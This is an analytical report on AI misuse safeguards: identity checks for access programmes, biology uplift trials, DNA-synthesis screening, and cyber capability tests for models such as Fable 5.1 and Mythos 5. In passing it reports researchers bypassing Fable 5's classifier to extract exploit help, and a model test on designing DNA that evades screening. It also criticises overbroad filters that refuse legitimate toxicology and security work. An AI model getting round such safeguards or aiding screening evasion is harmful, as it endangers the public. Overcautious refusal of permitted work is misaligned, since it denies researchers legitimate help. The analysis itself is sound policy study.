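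A passport check would have let some Americans back in sooner, but introducing one overnight would have been difficult. Many Americans have no passport, a driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship, and a company's account may cover thousands of employees whom the provider has never individually identified. When people use the model through an AI agent or a product built on it, the provider may know the developer but not the users.

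Nationality is also poor evidence of intent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 75% of honest users and 90% of malicious users are foreign nationals. A foreign user would be only about 1.2 times as likely to be malicious as the average user, but a ban on foreigners would shut out three-quarters of honest users. Export controls have other aims, such as keeping a capability from rival states, but nationality is only a rough guide there too, because a foreign government can recruit a citizen or use a reseller.

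### What banks have learned about knowing their customers

Helton compares Anthropic's programme to the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that banks have followed for decades. A bank must identify each customer, learn what their normal activity looks like so that unusual transactions stand out, and examine risky customers more closely. Similarly, an AI provider can verify an account, watch for unusual requests, and review offensive security work more strictly. US law made banks responsible for failing to carry out their checks, and Helton wonders whether AI companies will one day face similar liability for crimes their models speed up.

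The results in banking are discouraging. Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimated that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that banks and other businesses spend over a hundred times more on compliance than authorities recover from criminals. Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) reported that authorities in the European Union ultimately confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014.

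Both estimates depend on guesses about how much money criminals make. They also leave out crimes the rules deterred and cases where bank records helped convict someone but no money was recovered. They do show that a system can check nearly every customer and still intercept very little criminal money.

Banks have also dropped customers they considered too risky, a practice called de-risking. GAO surveyed banks near the US border with Mexico for *Derisking along the Southwest Border* (2018) and estimated that 80% had closed accounts because of money laundering risk. The same share had limited or refused accounts for types of customer that attract more scrutiny from regulators. Some closures were justified, since banks often had reports of suspicious activity. But a bank may face a large fine for keeping a criminal and loses only a small account by turning away an honest shopkeeper, so refusing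 a whole category of customers can be cheaper than examining each one.

This lesson about incentives probably applies best to AI. A news story about one approved attacker would hurt a provider far more than a hundred unpublicized rejections of independent researchers. If the law made providers liable for every mistaken approval but not for mistaken refusals, they would first turn away small firms and people from unfamiliar countries, because these applicants cost the most to check and bring in the least revenue.

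The figures on criminal money carry over less well to AI providers. A launderer usually needs to move money repeatedly, and a bank sees the amounts and recipients but rarely the crime behind them. An AI provider can read a user's requests, which gives it much better evidence of misuse once an account is active. However, it cannot take back an answer, whereas a bank can freeze money it has already received. In both cases, criminals can look for the institution with the weakest checks. Banking rules at least apply to every licensed bank, but an attacker who fails an AI provider's check can download an open-weight model.

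Banks check almost everyone who wants an account, including people who pose no plausible risk. An AI provider can let the public use an ordinary model without proving their identity and check only those who want dangerous capabilities. If one user in 200 needs such a capability and each check costs $2, checking only those users costs an average of one cent per user. Rejected applicants also keep the ordinary service, as under Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, whereas someone refused by every bank may struggle to receive wages. Applicants lose that advantage if the provider closes their whole account over a failed check.

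### Checks on rented computing power

Some proposals would have the companies that rent out computers check their customers. Someone who cannot get help from a guarded model may rent chips to run an open-weight one or train their own. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies verify customers who buy very large amounts of advanced computing power and report high-risk cases to the government. Ordinary customers would fall below the threshold, so only a few big buyers would bear the burden.

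In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a broader rule that would require cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, including the real owners behind a business, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could aid cyberattacks. The proposal rested on a 2021 presidential order on cyberattacks and a 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reporting duty. The 2021 order remained, but Commerce had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

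A threshold based on computing power works much better for identifying people who train large models than people who misuse existing ones. An attacker who runs an open-weight model for a few hours uses no more computing power than many small businesses, so a threshold high enough to exempt those businesses would also exempt the attacker. The Commerce proposal has no such threshold for identity checks, but it covers only foreign customers. A foreign attacker could avoid the check by using an American front company, while a student in Nairobi would have to prove her identity to rent one server.

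### Making the check fairer and harder to cheat

Outside credentials can save honest applicants from proving the same thing repeatedly, and the bodies that issue them can know a profession better than an AI company does. Anthropic already accepts accreditations from bodies such as CREST, which certifies security testers, and membership of FIRST, an association of incident response teams. But these credentials take time and money to earn, and they are better evidence of skill than of honesty. Accepting many kinds of credentials, including a record of published research or open-source work, would help newcomers more than adding another expensive certificate.

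Cryptography can reduce the loss of privacy by letting a user prove one fact without revealing the rest. An issuer, such as a government or a professional body, scrambles each fact about the user with a random number and signs the resulting list. The user later reveals a single fact, such as "licensed microbiologist", along with its random number. The provider scrambles that fact in the same way and confirms that the result is on the signed list, but learns nothing about her name or birthday. More advanced versions hide the signature, so two companies cannot use it to recognise the same person.

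A provider can ban users without knowing their names. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes giving each person one credential that produces a different pseudonym at each service. A banned user who came back would have the same pseudonym, so the provider could refuse her. But the provider couldn't give her name to the police, which removes much of the deterrent for someone who fears prison. An independent body could hold the name and release it only under a court order, but a dissident would then have to trust both that body and the court.

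By the end of 2026, EU countries are due to offer citizens digital identity wallets that can share selected facts about the holder. Anthropic currently doesn't accept digital IDs, so its users can't verify themselves this way. Even if they could, someone paid to verify on another person's behalf could generate the proof on her own phone and then hand over the account. Asking for a new proof at random moments would make renting her identity more expensive, but it would also interrupt honest users.

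Sponsorship could help people who have no public record, because a sponsor may know things about them that no document shows. A university could vouch for a visiting student, or a bug bounty platform for a hunter who has reported flaws responsibly for years. To discourage careless or paid sponsorship, the provider could limit how many people one sponsor may add and review a sponsor's other nominees after a serious breach. If these measures are too strict, sponsors will vouch only for people they have known for years, and newcomers will be no better off. Sponsorship also doesn't help when the institution is the concern, as it was for the virologists whose work a military institute would have hosted.

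Appeals correct some mistakes. No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost AI accounts, wants every appeal to receive a real review and a real reason. Providers have some grounds for keeping reasons vague, because an attacker could use them to improve his next attempt. They could still tell a user which category of evidence counted against him, such as his location, documents or requests, and have someone who did not make the original decision review the case. A user flagged for his location could then respond by showing that he lives in New Zealand, while an attacker would learn little that he could not have guessed.

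Anthropic's published ban figures are too coarse to show how often such mistakes happen. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It reported almost eight times as many bans for the first half of 2026, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%. The totals do not separate people banned after an identity check from spammers and account farms, so they don't show whether the Russian passport holders' complaints are justified.

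The unpublished approval rates for access programmes would be most useful alongside waiting times, a breakdown by country, and the number of people who abandoned their applications. A low approval rate for small firms would not prove unfairness, since more impostors may pose as small firms than as banks. A provider could check for unfairness by having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of rejections. To measure wrongful admissions, it could hire testers to apply with sham companies and borrowed identities, as GAO's investigators did, and publish how many were approved.

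## Where do biology studies show that misuse can be hindered at low cost to science?

Even a fair identity check takes honest users' time and reduces their privacy, so it is worth requiring only for help that would make a malicious user much more dangerous. In biology, researchers estimate this increase in danger with uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. The trials suggest that the help most useful to a beginner in the lab is also help that honest biologists need every day. A safeguard therefore has to target something narrower if it is to hinder misuse without greatly burdening science.

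### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign people to attempt the same task either with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Random assignment spreads talent and experience roughly evenly between the groups, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI. In a small trial, chance can still put the best people in one group.

Researchers often report the result as a ratio, which can mislead. The uplift is twofold whether AI raises the success rate from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%, but in a hundred attempts, the first change adds one success and the second adds thirty.

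The answer also depends on what the trial measures. In a planning trial, participants write out how they would carry out a project, and experts grade the plan against a list of necessary elements. In a computer-based trial, they answer questions or write code. In a wet-lab trial, they work at a bench and succeed only if the cells grow or the DNA is correct. Participants can earn marks for planning a step they could never perform, and they can answer exam questions using written knowledge, which AI models have in abundance. Bench work also requires manual skill, and a mistake may take days to show.

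Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. Several of the problems they described hardly arise in drug trials. A patient in the comparison group usually can't get an experimental drug, but anyone can open a chatbot. Researchers can lend participants locked-down laptops, or offer an amnesty at the end and exclude the data of anyone who admits to cheating. A company may also update the model during the trial, and one interviewee had noticed the same model refusing more requests than before. Researchers also can't hide from participants whether they have AI, so participants' expectations may affect how they perform.

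Other problems limit what a trial can show about misuse. Volunteers stand in for attackers, who may be more determined or more skilled. Each trial follows one route to a harmful outcome, so finding no uplift there does not rule it out elsewhere. A trial also measures how well people use a model today, while a company about to release the model needs to know how well they will use it after a few years of practice. Commercial or security concerns also made three of the 16 studies that the interviewees discussed unlikely ever to be published.

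### What the trials found

The first trials found that AI gave people little help in planning biological attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two of them. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement in the accuracy of their plans for a biological threat, which could have been due to chance. The research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI.

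Reported uplift was higher by 2025. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published studies, lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. These ratios come without a statistical test, so they don't show how much of the difference was due to chance.

The largest gain from AI was on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Participants with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. They were 4.16 times as accurate as participants with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

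Expert scores were available for four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. This comparison may favor the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. But the trial may have understated the models' usefulness, because the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. Ten of the participants alternated between having AI and not having it instead of being randomly assigned, which weakens the design.

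Laboratory work produced very different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest wet-lab trial so far, which the research group Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is used in gene therapies. Staff gave participants safety training and goals, but no instructions for reaching those goals. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

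Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In one of those tasks, growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The AI group also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI hindered people.

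The trial is better evidence against a huge effect of AI than against a moderate one, and it does not show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Smaller wet-lab trials do not settle whether AI provides uplift. The results of a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), tended to favour AI use, while an eight-person Anthropic trial found no evidence of uplift.

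### Why the bench result may already be out of date

In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) offered an explanation for the Active Site result based on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many people instead read the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing a task and struggle to write down. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set before joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into their final attempt with the right pieces and a workable method, and 12 of those succeeded.

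The success rate in the lab work was therefore as high as 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count. People who chose correctly may also have been more skilled at lab work, so the others might not have matched that rate even if they had chosen correctly. Still, about half of the group that ordered materials had failed before manual skill mattered, partly because of bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

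By December 2026, the models in both large trials were about a year and a half old and several generations behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting, virologists scored 22.1% in their own specialities, the best model at the test's launch scored 43.8%, and Anthropic reported 56% for Mythos 5 in June 2026. A repeat of the Active Site trial with today's models could easily show a larger effect, though higher test scores do not guarantee one.

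Trials on this scale cannot keep up with new models. One of the trial's organisers said that it cost $1.9 million and that four people worked on it for over a year (METR, 2026). Four new frontier models came out while it was running. He suggested running such a trial about every six months and relying on quicker tests in between. This schedule is reasonable for a model that its developer can restrict later, but not for an open-weight model.

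The newer evidence comes mainly from small planning trials. For the June 2026 launch of Mythos 5, Anthropic gave five teams of three an early version without its usual refusals and asked them to plan a biological catastrophe. Most teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps and the least help with obtaining and producing an agent. Every plan still had at least one critical gap. The teams rated their own uplift, and Anthropic mentions no comparison group for this trial.

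Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a planning trial that compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, the Chinese model discussed earlier. Comparing a new model with one that attackers could use instead is a sensible way to estimate the extra risk of releasing it. But Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, and the trial can't support that conclusion. It was too small for statistical significance, one outlier distorted the results, and comparing two models with each other doesn't show how much either helps beyond the internet alone.

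### Who gains most, and at which stage

AI may add more to the danger posed by people with some training than to that posed by novices, even though novices have the most to learn. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. Specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A state laboratory may improve only slightly, but a slight improvement to an advanced weapons programme could matter more than a large one to a beginner's failed experiment.

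The trials are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. In OpenAI's GPT-4 study, AI improved the accuracy of experts' plans by 0.88 points out of 10 and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5 gave more help to users who knew more. METR's author wants researchers to start designing trials for teams of experts. Such teams are harder to recruit, and their success at new research is harder to score.

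One of Anthropic's tests shows how much honest experts could gain too. Anthropic asked six two-person teams, each a biologist and an AI specialist, to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease with the help of Mythos 5. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five, so this is weak evidence that the model made up for missing expertise. The time saving is more striking, since graders estimated that such a plan would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams had 16 hours. A filter that stopped a weapon designer from saving that much time would do the same to a plant pathologist.

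In the lab, AI helped novices most clearly with growing cells. Blocking that help would be a poor choice, because researchers grow cells to study cancer, test drugs and make vaccines, and because the skill is easy to learn elsewhere. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, October 2026) argues that beginners can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it, but that fixing a failure nobody has documented takes years of experience. It notes that US universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living systems. These figures suggest how many legitimate users a block on basic laboratory help would affect. They also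 weaken the idea that inexperience will stop an attacker, since so many people already have the skills.

The risk of an attack probably rises more slowly than success in a trial. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future version of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is a judgement, and similar forecasters had expected far more participants to finish the 2025 trial than did. But a slower rise in risk makes sense, because most people who learn to handle viruses don't want to harm anyone.

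### Sorting biology by danger and demand

A safeguard can hinder misuse with the least burden on science where AI help would benefit a malicious user a lot and few honest people need the same help. The table sorts four broad areas by these two criteria. The entries are judgements, because the trials cover only parts of biology and none of them counted honest users.

| Area | What a malicious user gains | Honest demand | Suitable safeguard |
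|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday health, such as symptoms and lab results | Almost nothing | Most of the public, as well as doctors and students | None beyond ordinary monitoring |
| General laboratory skills, such as growing cells | Some speed, mostly for novices, who could also learn from videos or a course | Hundreds of thousands of students and staff | Answer, and rely on checks at later stages |
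| Virology and toxicology | Potentially a lot, especially for someone with training | Vaccine makers, drug developers, hospitals and public health laboratories | General explanations for everyone, detailed help for verified users |
| Deliberately making pathogens more dangerous | Potentially the most, even for an expert | A small number of specialist laboratories | Block for the public, with access only for specific, vetted projects |

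The first two rows are fairly easy to defend. Anthropic's narrowing of Fable 5's filter in August 2026 was a step in that direction.

Virology and toxicology are the hardest areas because both the danger and the demand are substantial. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic rated its help as close to a specialist's in a few areas, such as choosing among candidate substances. A drug developer would want the same help as a malicious user, so restricting topics does not separate the two well. Access for vetted scientists is therefore most useful here.

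The case for a strict block on the last area rests more on how bad the harm could be than on measured uplift. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and experiments confirmed the design. The nearest result is with viruses that infect only bacteria. Researchers used AI models to generate complete genomes, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked. If a provider waited for similar proof with a human virus, the block would come only after someone had made one.

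Marshall and colleagues argue that only a "tiny fraction" of biological knowledge could lead to catastrophe, while biomedicine has produced tens of millions of articles. They did not measure the fraction. Even if it is tiny, the share of articles blocked is a poor guide to the burden on science, because a small field such as pandemic preparedness can matter a great deal.

Experts also have alternatives to a chatbot. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of AI tools built for biology, such as models that design proteins, in which 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Leaving dangerous data out of a tool's training helps, but others can undo the protection. The developers of Evo 2, which generates DNA sequences, excluded viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later restored a modest ability to work with such viruses by training the model further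 on 110 of them. A block in a general-purpose model therefore hinders novices, who need patient explanation, more than specialists who can run these tools themselves.

### Would a narrow block have stopped vaccines or captopril?

A critic might reply that medicine has always depended on dangerous research, so even a narrow block would do damage. Anthropic itself gives two examples. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

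The case of captopril counts only against broad filters. Developing the drug took toxicology and drug design, and nobody had to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a block limited to the last row of the table would not have affected the work. Anthropic's filter as it stood in August 2026 probably would have, since it still sent questions about toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. A chemist trying to develop a drug from another venom would have lost the best model's help when it was most useful.

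Vaccine research is harder to separate from misuse. Growing a virus differs from enhancing it, and makers of live vaccines usually want a virus weaker than the natural one. But to make sure it stays weak, they need to know which changes could make it dangerous again. To keep vaccines up to date, researchers also try to predict which mutations will let a virus escape existing immunity, and an attacker might want the same information. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models for these predictions and measured the effects of mutations in the laboratory.

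How much a block hinders legitimate research depends on where the provider draws the line. If the block covers only requests to design or produce a more dangerous pathogen, most vaccine work can continue. If it also covers predicting how a virus might change, it hinders people preparing for the next pandemic. Some of the virologists in Anthropic's misuse report worked close to this line, and their research could have served legitimate or harmful purposes.

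The number of people affected should be small enough to vet. As an invented example, if 200 laboratories do such work and each spends 20 hours a year applying for access, at $100 an hour, the total cost is $400,000. Using the deliberately low pandemic cost of $10 billion from the earlier calculation, the block would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a pandemic by one in 25,000. That total leaves out the research lost when a good laboratory fails the vetting or gives up on it. This research could easily be worth more than the time spent applying, so a narrow block places a small burden on science only if good laboratories can get through the vetting.

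Narrow safeguards also take longer to build than broad ones, as the launch of Fable 5 showed. METR's author therefore argues that companies should build biological safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, so that they have time to learn from customers' complaints and reduce false positives.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

An attacker with a plan still needs biological material. One way to get it is to order synthetic DNA, which suppliers make from a sequence the customer sends. Chan and colleagues describe this step as a critical control point because it turns a computer design into a physical object. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins. If a sequence matches, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

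Users can't avoid checks on genome orders by switching to another AI model. An order is also a stronger sign of possible misuse than a question, because thousands of students may ask how a virus works but very few will try to buy its genome.

Most honest customers wouldn't notice that orders are screened. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1% of them, and each flagged order takes an hour of staff time at $100. With these invented figures, the reviews would cost an average of $1 per order, and 99% of orders would go through without questions. Nearly all the flagged customers would be honest. A virologist at a known institute would have to answer an email and perhaps wait a few days. A new company or a community laboratory might find it harder to prove its purpose, as it might with an AI provider.

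The most basic gap in screening is that an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't do it. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not bind privately funded buyers. In May 2025, a presidential order told officials to revise or replace the framework. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites an open letter from that year in which campaigners were still asking for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. Laboratories can also increasingly make DNA on benchtop machines instead of ordering it. Screening does not stop someone from stealing a pathogen or collecting one from nature.

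AI tools are opening another gap in screening software, which has largely checked sequences for similarity to known threats. These tools can now design sequences that work like those threats but look quite different. One response is software that predicts what a sequence would do, such as Fourth Eon's.

General-purpose models can also help with evasion. In June 2026, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could design DNA that would get past screening and still work. The model succeeded for two of ten pathogens on at least one screening method, below Anthropic's threshold of all ten for even a low level of concern. In a less reassuring test that Chan and colleagues describe, every AI agent outperformed the median human expert on tasks that included evading screening.

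Help with evading these checks is therefore one of the best things for an AI provider to block. Only people who build or test the screening have a legitimate need for detailed advice, and they are few enough to vet individually. Blocking such help also helps keep the checks effective against attackers who use other companies' models, as long as those models can't give the same advice.

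## Where do cybersecurity studies show that attackers can be hindered more than defenders?

Hacking help is harder to restrict than advice on evading DNA screening, because defenders routinely use many of the same skills as attackers. Companies pay testers to break into their networks, and programmers search their own code for the flaws an intruder would look for. A broad block on hacking help therefore burdens far more honest people than a block on help with making biological viruses more dangerous.

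Two other differences from biology make the problem easier. Attacks on computers are frequent and victims often notice them, so providers can learn from experience without waiting for a catastrophe. Software can also be repaired, and once users have installed the fix for a flaw, nobody can use that flaw against them again, however good the attackers' AI models are. But the repair has to be quick. Markovic (2026), in *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)*, reported that attackers began using a flaw in a common remote login program within nine hours of its disclosure.

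### Who needs each task

Attackers and defenders do mostly the same work to find a flaw, prove that it is real, and build a useful exploit. Attackers then use the exploit to enter a network, gain permissions and move between computers, while defenders try to patch the flaw first. The table compares who needs each task with the rules for Claude Fable 5.1, based on Anthropic's documents from July and September 2026. The entries on who needs each task are judgements.

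| Task | Defenders who need it | What an attacker gains | What Fable 5.1's filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Everyone who writes or maintains software | A starting point for an attack | Allows it in source code, blocks it in compiled programs |
| Proving that it is real | People who report flaws and the maintainers who receive the reports | Knowledge that the flaw is worth pursuing | No separate published rule |
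| Building a working exploit | Penetration testers, red teams, some bug bounty hunters | A usable weapon | Blocks it |
| Running an intrusion | Penetration testers and red teams, with the owner's permission | Access to data or money | Blocks it |
| Patching | Everyone who runs software | Very little, although a published patch shows where the flaw was | Allows it |

Anthropic sorts tasks partly by whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. It treats taking malware apart as benign and building a persistence mechanism, which lets malware survive a restart, as high-risk. An incident responder should therefore be able to ask how a malicious program survives a restart, while an intruder's request to build such a mechanism should be blocked. Even a filter that applied these rules perfectly would hinder some defenders, because Anthropic bans help with evading antivirus software while acknowledging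 that defenders regularly use such techniques.

### How much AI helps with hacking

Most of the evidence comes from tests of AI models working alone, not from trials comparing people with and without AI. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports one such trial. Sixty-two volunteers from Meta, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a similar one with the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model. Everyone used the model second, so practice could have exaggerated its benefit but probably didn't hide one. The model is now more than two years old, so the result is a poor guide to what today's models add.

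Later evidence about people is less rigorous. In May 2026, early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 told Axios that skilled people still had to direct the models and check their results (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). Anthropic's records of misuse, as summarised by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggest that AI let some low-skilled attackers work at the level of much more capable ones. Those records have no comparison group and omit attackers who used other companies' models.

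The UK's AISI tests what AI models can do without human help, partly by measuring the longest hacking tasks they can complete 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from the eight months it had estimated in November 2025. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

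AISI also builds simulated networks that a model must break into from start to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both networks in use that spring, though it completed the harder one in only three of ten attempts. These networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results apply best to poorly defended organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported on 1 December that two models had solved AISI's hardest network yet, which contained no deliberately planted flaw.

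An intrusion test combines several tasks, so it can't show which of them a provider should block. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them. To measure exploitation, it combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they relied on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

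No public benchmark for finding software flaws was hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had published. The total exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. This increase might partly reflect funding rather than a leap in ability. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. One of the five was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low.

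Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. It thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Later data weaken the claim about severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

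### Does the evidence support Fable 5.1's line?

When Fable 5 launched in June, its classifier was designed to block both the discovery of flaws and the development of exploits (The Hacker News, 2026). In July, Anthropic said it aimed to block only the discovery of flaws that other widely available models could not find. That aim is sensible but hard to apply, because the classifier has to allow or block a request before anyone knows which flaws the code contains.

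For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a distinction that a filter can see. Users may search source code, which a program's owner normally has, but not compiled programs, which are often all an attacker has. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, the same model without the safeguards, against two earlier models:

| Result | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at least a crash in open-source software | 79.4% of trials | 80.0% | 78.7% |
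| Took full control of a program in the same test | 4 targets | 13 | 17 |
| Built a working exploit from known Firefox crashes | 52.4% of trials | 88.4% | 98.0% |

Fable 5.1 was about as good as Opus 5 at finding vulnerabilities but much better at exploiting them. Opus 5 was already public and could search source code, so letting Fable 5.1 do the same gave attackers little new capability. Blocking exploitation withheld most of what the newer model added.

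These tests have limits. The discovery test used about 830 places in open-source projects where a crash was already known to be possible, and it counted any memory crash as a find. It would not show whether the newest model can find subtler flaws, though AISI's December result suggests that the best models might. Full control was rare, at about 2% of targets, and the Firefox test left out the sandbox that normally contains an attack on the browser.

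Another reason to block exploits is that attackers can work backwards from a patch to build one, while defenders rarely need an exploit to install an update. ExploitBench imitates this kind of attack by giving a model a vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes it. Mythos 5.1 achieved full control in 222 of 410 runs, with the engine's usual protections switched on. An attacker with that ability could threaten everyone who had not yet updated.

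Attackers can try to get around the line by finding a flaw with Fable 5.1 and building the exploit with another model. In July, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 built no full exploits in the 41 difficult tasks described earlier, so an attacker who needed a full exploit would have been stuck on flaws that difficult, but not on easier ones. The block will protect less as open-weight models improve at exploitation. The distinction between source code and compiled programs also does little to protect open-source software, since attackers can read its source code too.

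### What it costs to prove a flaw

A report of a flaw is much more useful with proof. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) advises software teams to treat any report without a reproducible demonstration as a candidate, not a vulnerability. Maintainers have good reason to be strict. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports that Anthropic's open-source scanner produced for the project, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Most projects would probably see a lower rejection rate, because curl is unusually well checked.

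Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms partly because it could check its findings by building exploits, which it was good at. Fable 5.1's users can find flaws with it but lack this method of checking, which is the best one. Some of the work of sorting real flaws from false ones therefore moves to the maintainers, who often have the least time for it.

The gap between proving a flaw exists and exploiting it depends on the flaw. For a memory error, an input that crashes the program may be enough proof, and turning that crash into an exploit takes much more work. In Anthropic's test of open-source software, a crash scores 0.2 points and full control scores 1.0. But for a flaw that lets someone skip a login page, the proof and the exploit are nearly the same. Anthropic's list of blocked tasks includes exploit development but doesn't mention reproducing a crash, so a user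 can't be sure in advance which proofs the filter will allow. A defender can apply for verified access, but someone who finds one flaw a year may not bother to apply.

The ban on searching compiled programs has a similar drawback. A hospital that buys a medical device usually doesn't get the source code, so its security staff can't use the public model to check the device for flaws. They have to trust the manufacturer or get help from someone with access.

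### The June 2026 test of weaker models

Before blocking a task, a provider can check whether other models can already do it. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filter and got the model to identify vulnerabilities and produce one exploit demonstration. Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities, and every model tested, at least eight, could produce the demonstration.

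If those results are right, blocking the bypass barely hindered attackers, because it gave them almost nothing they didn't already have. The hypothetical filter in the earlier calculation broke even at an expected harm of $10,500 per malicious request, assuming that half of attackers could find a substitute. If 99% could, the break-even point would be about $526,000, and the new classifier's extra false positives would raise it further.

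The test result warrants some caution because Anthropic had a strong interest in it: the company was trying to get export controls lifted. Anthropic did not report how often each model succeeded or how much guidance it needed. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is also easier than finding it in a million lines. The test covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, and the same bypass might have revealed harder ones, although Anthropic said the bypass exposed no capability unique to its Mythos models.

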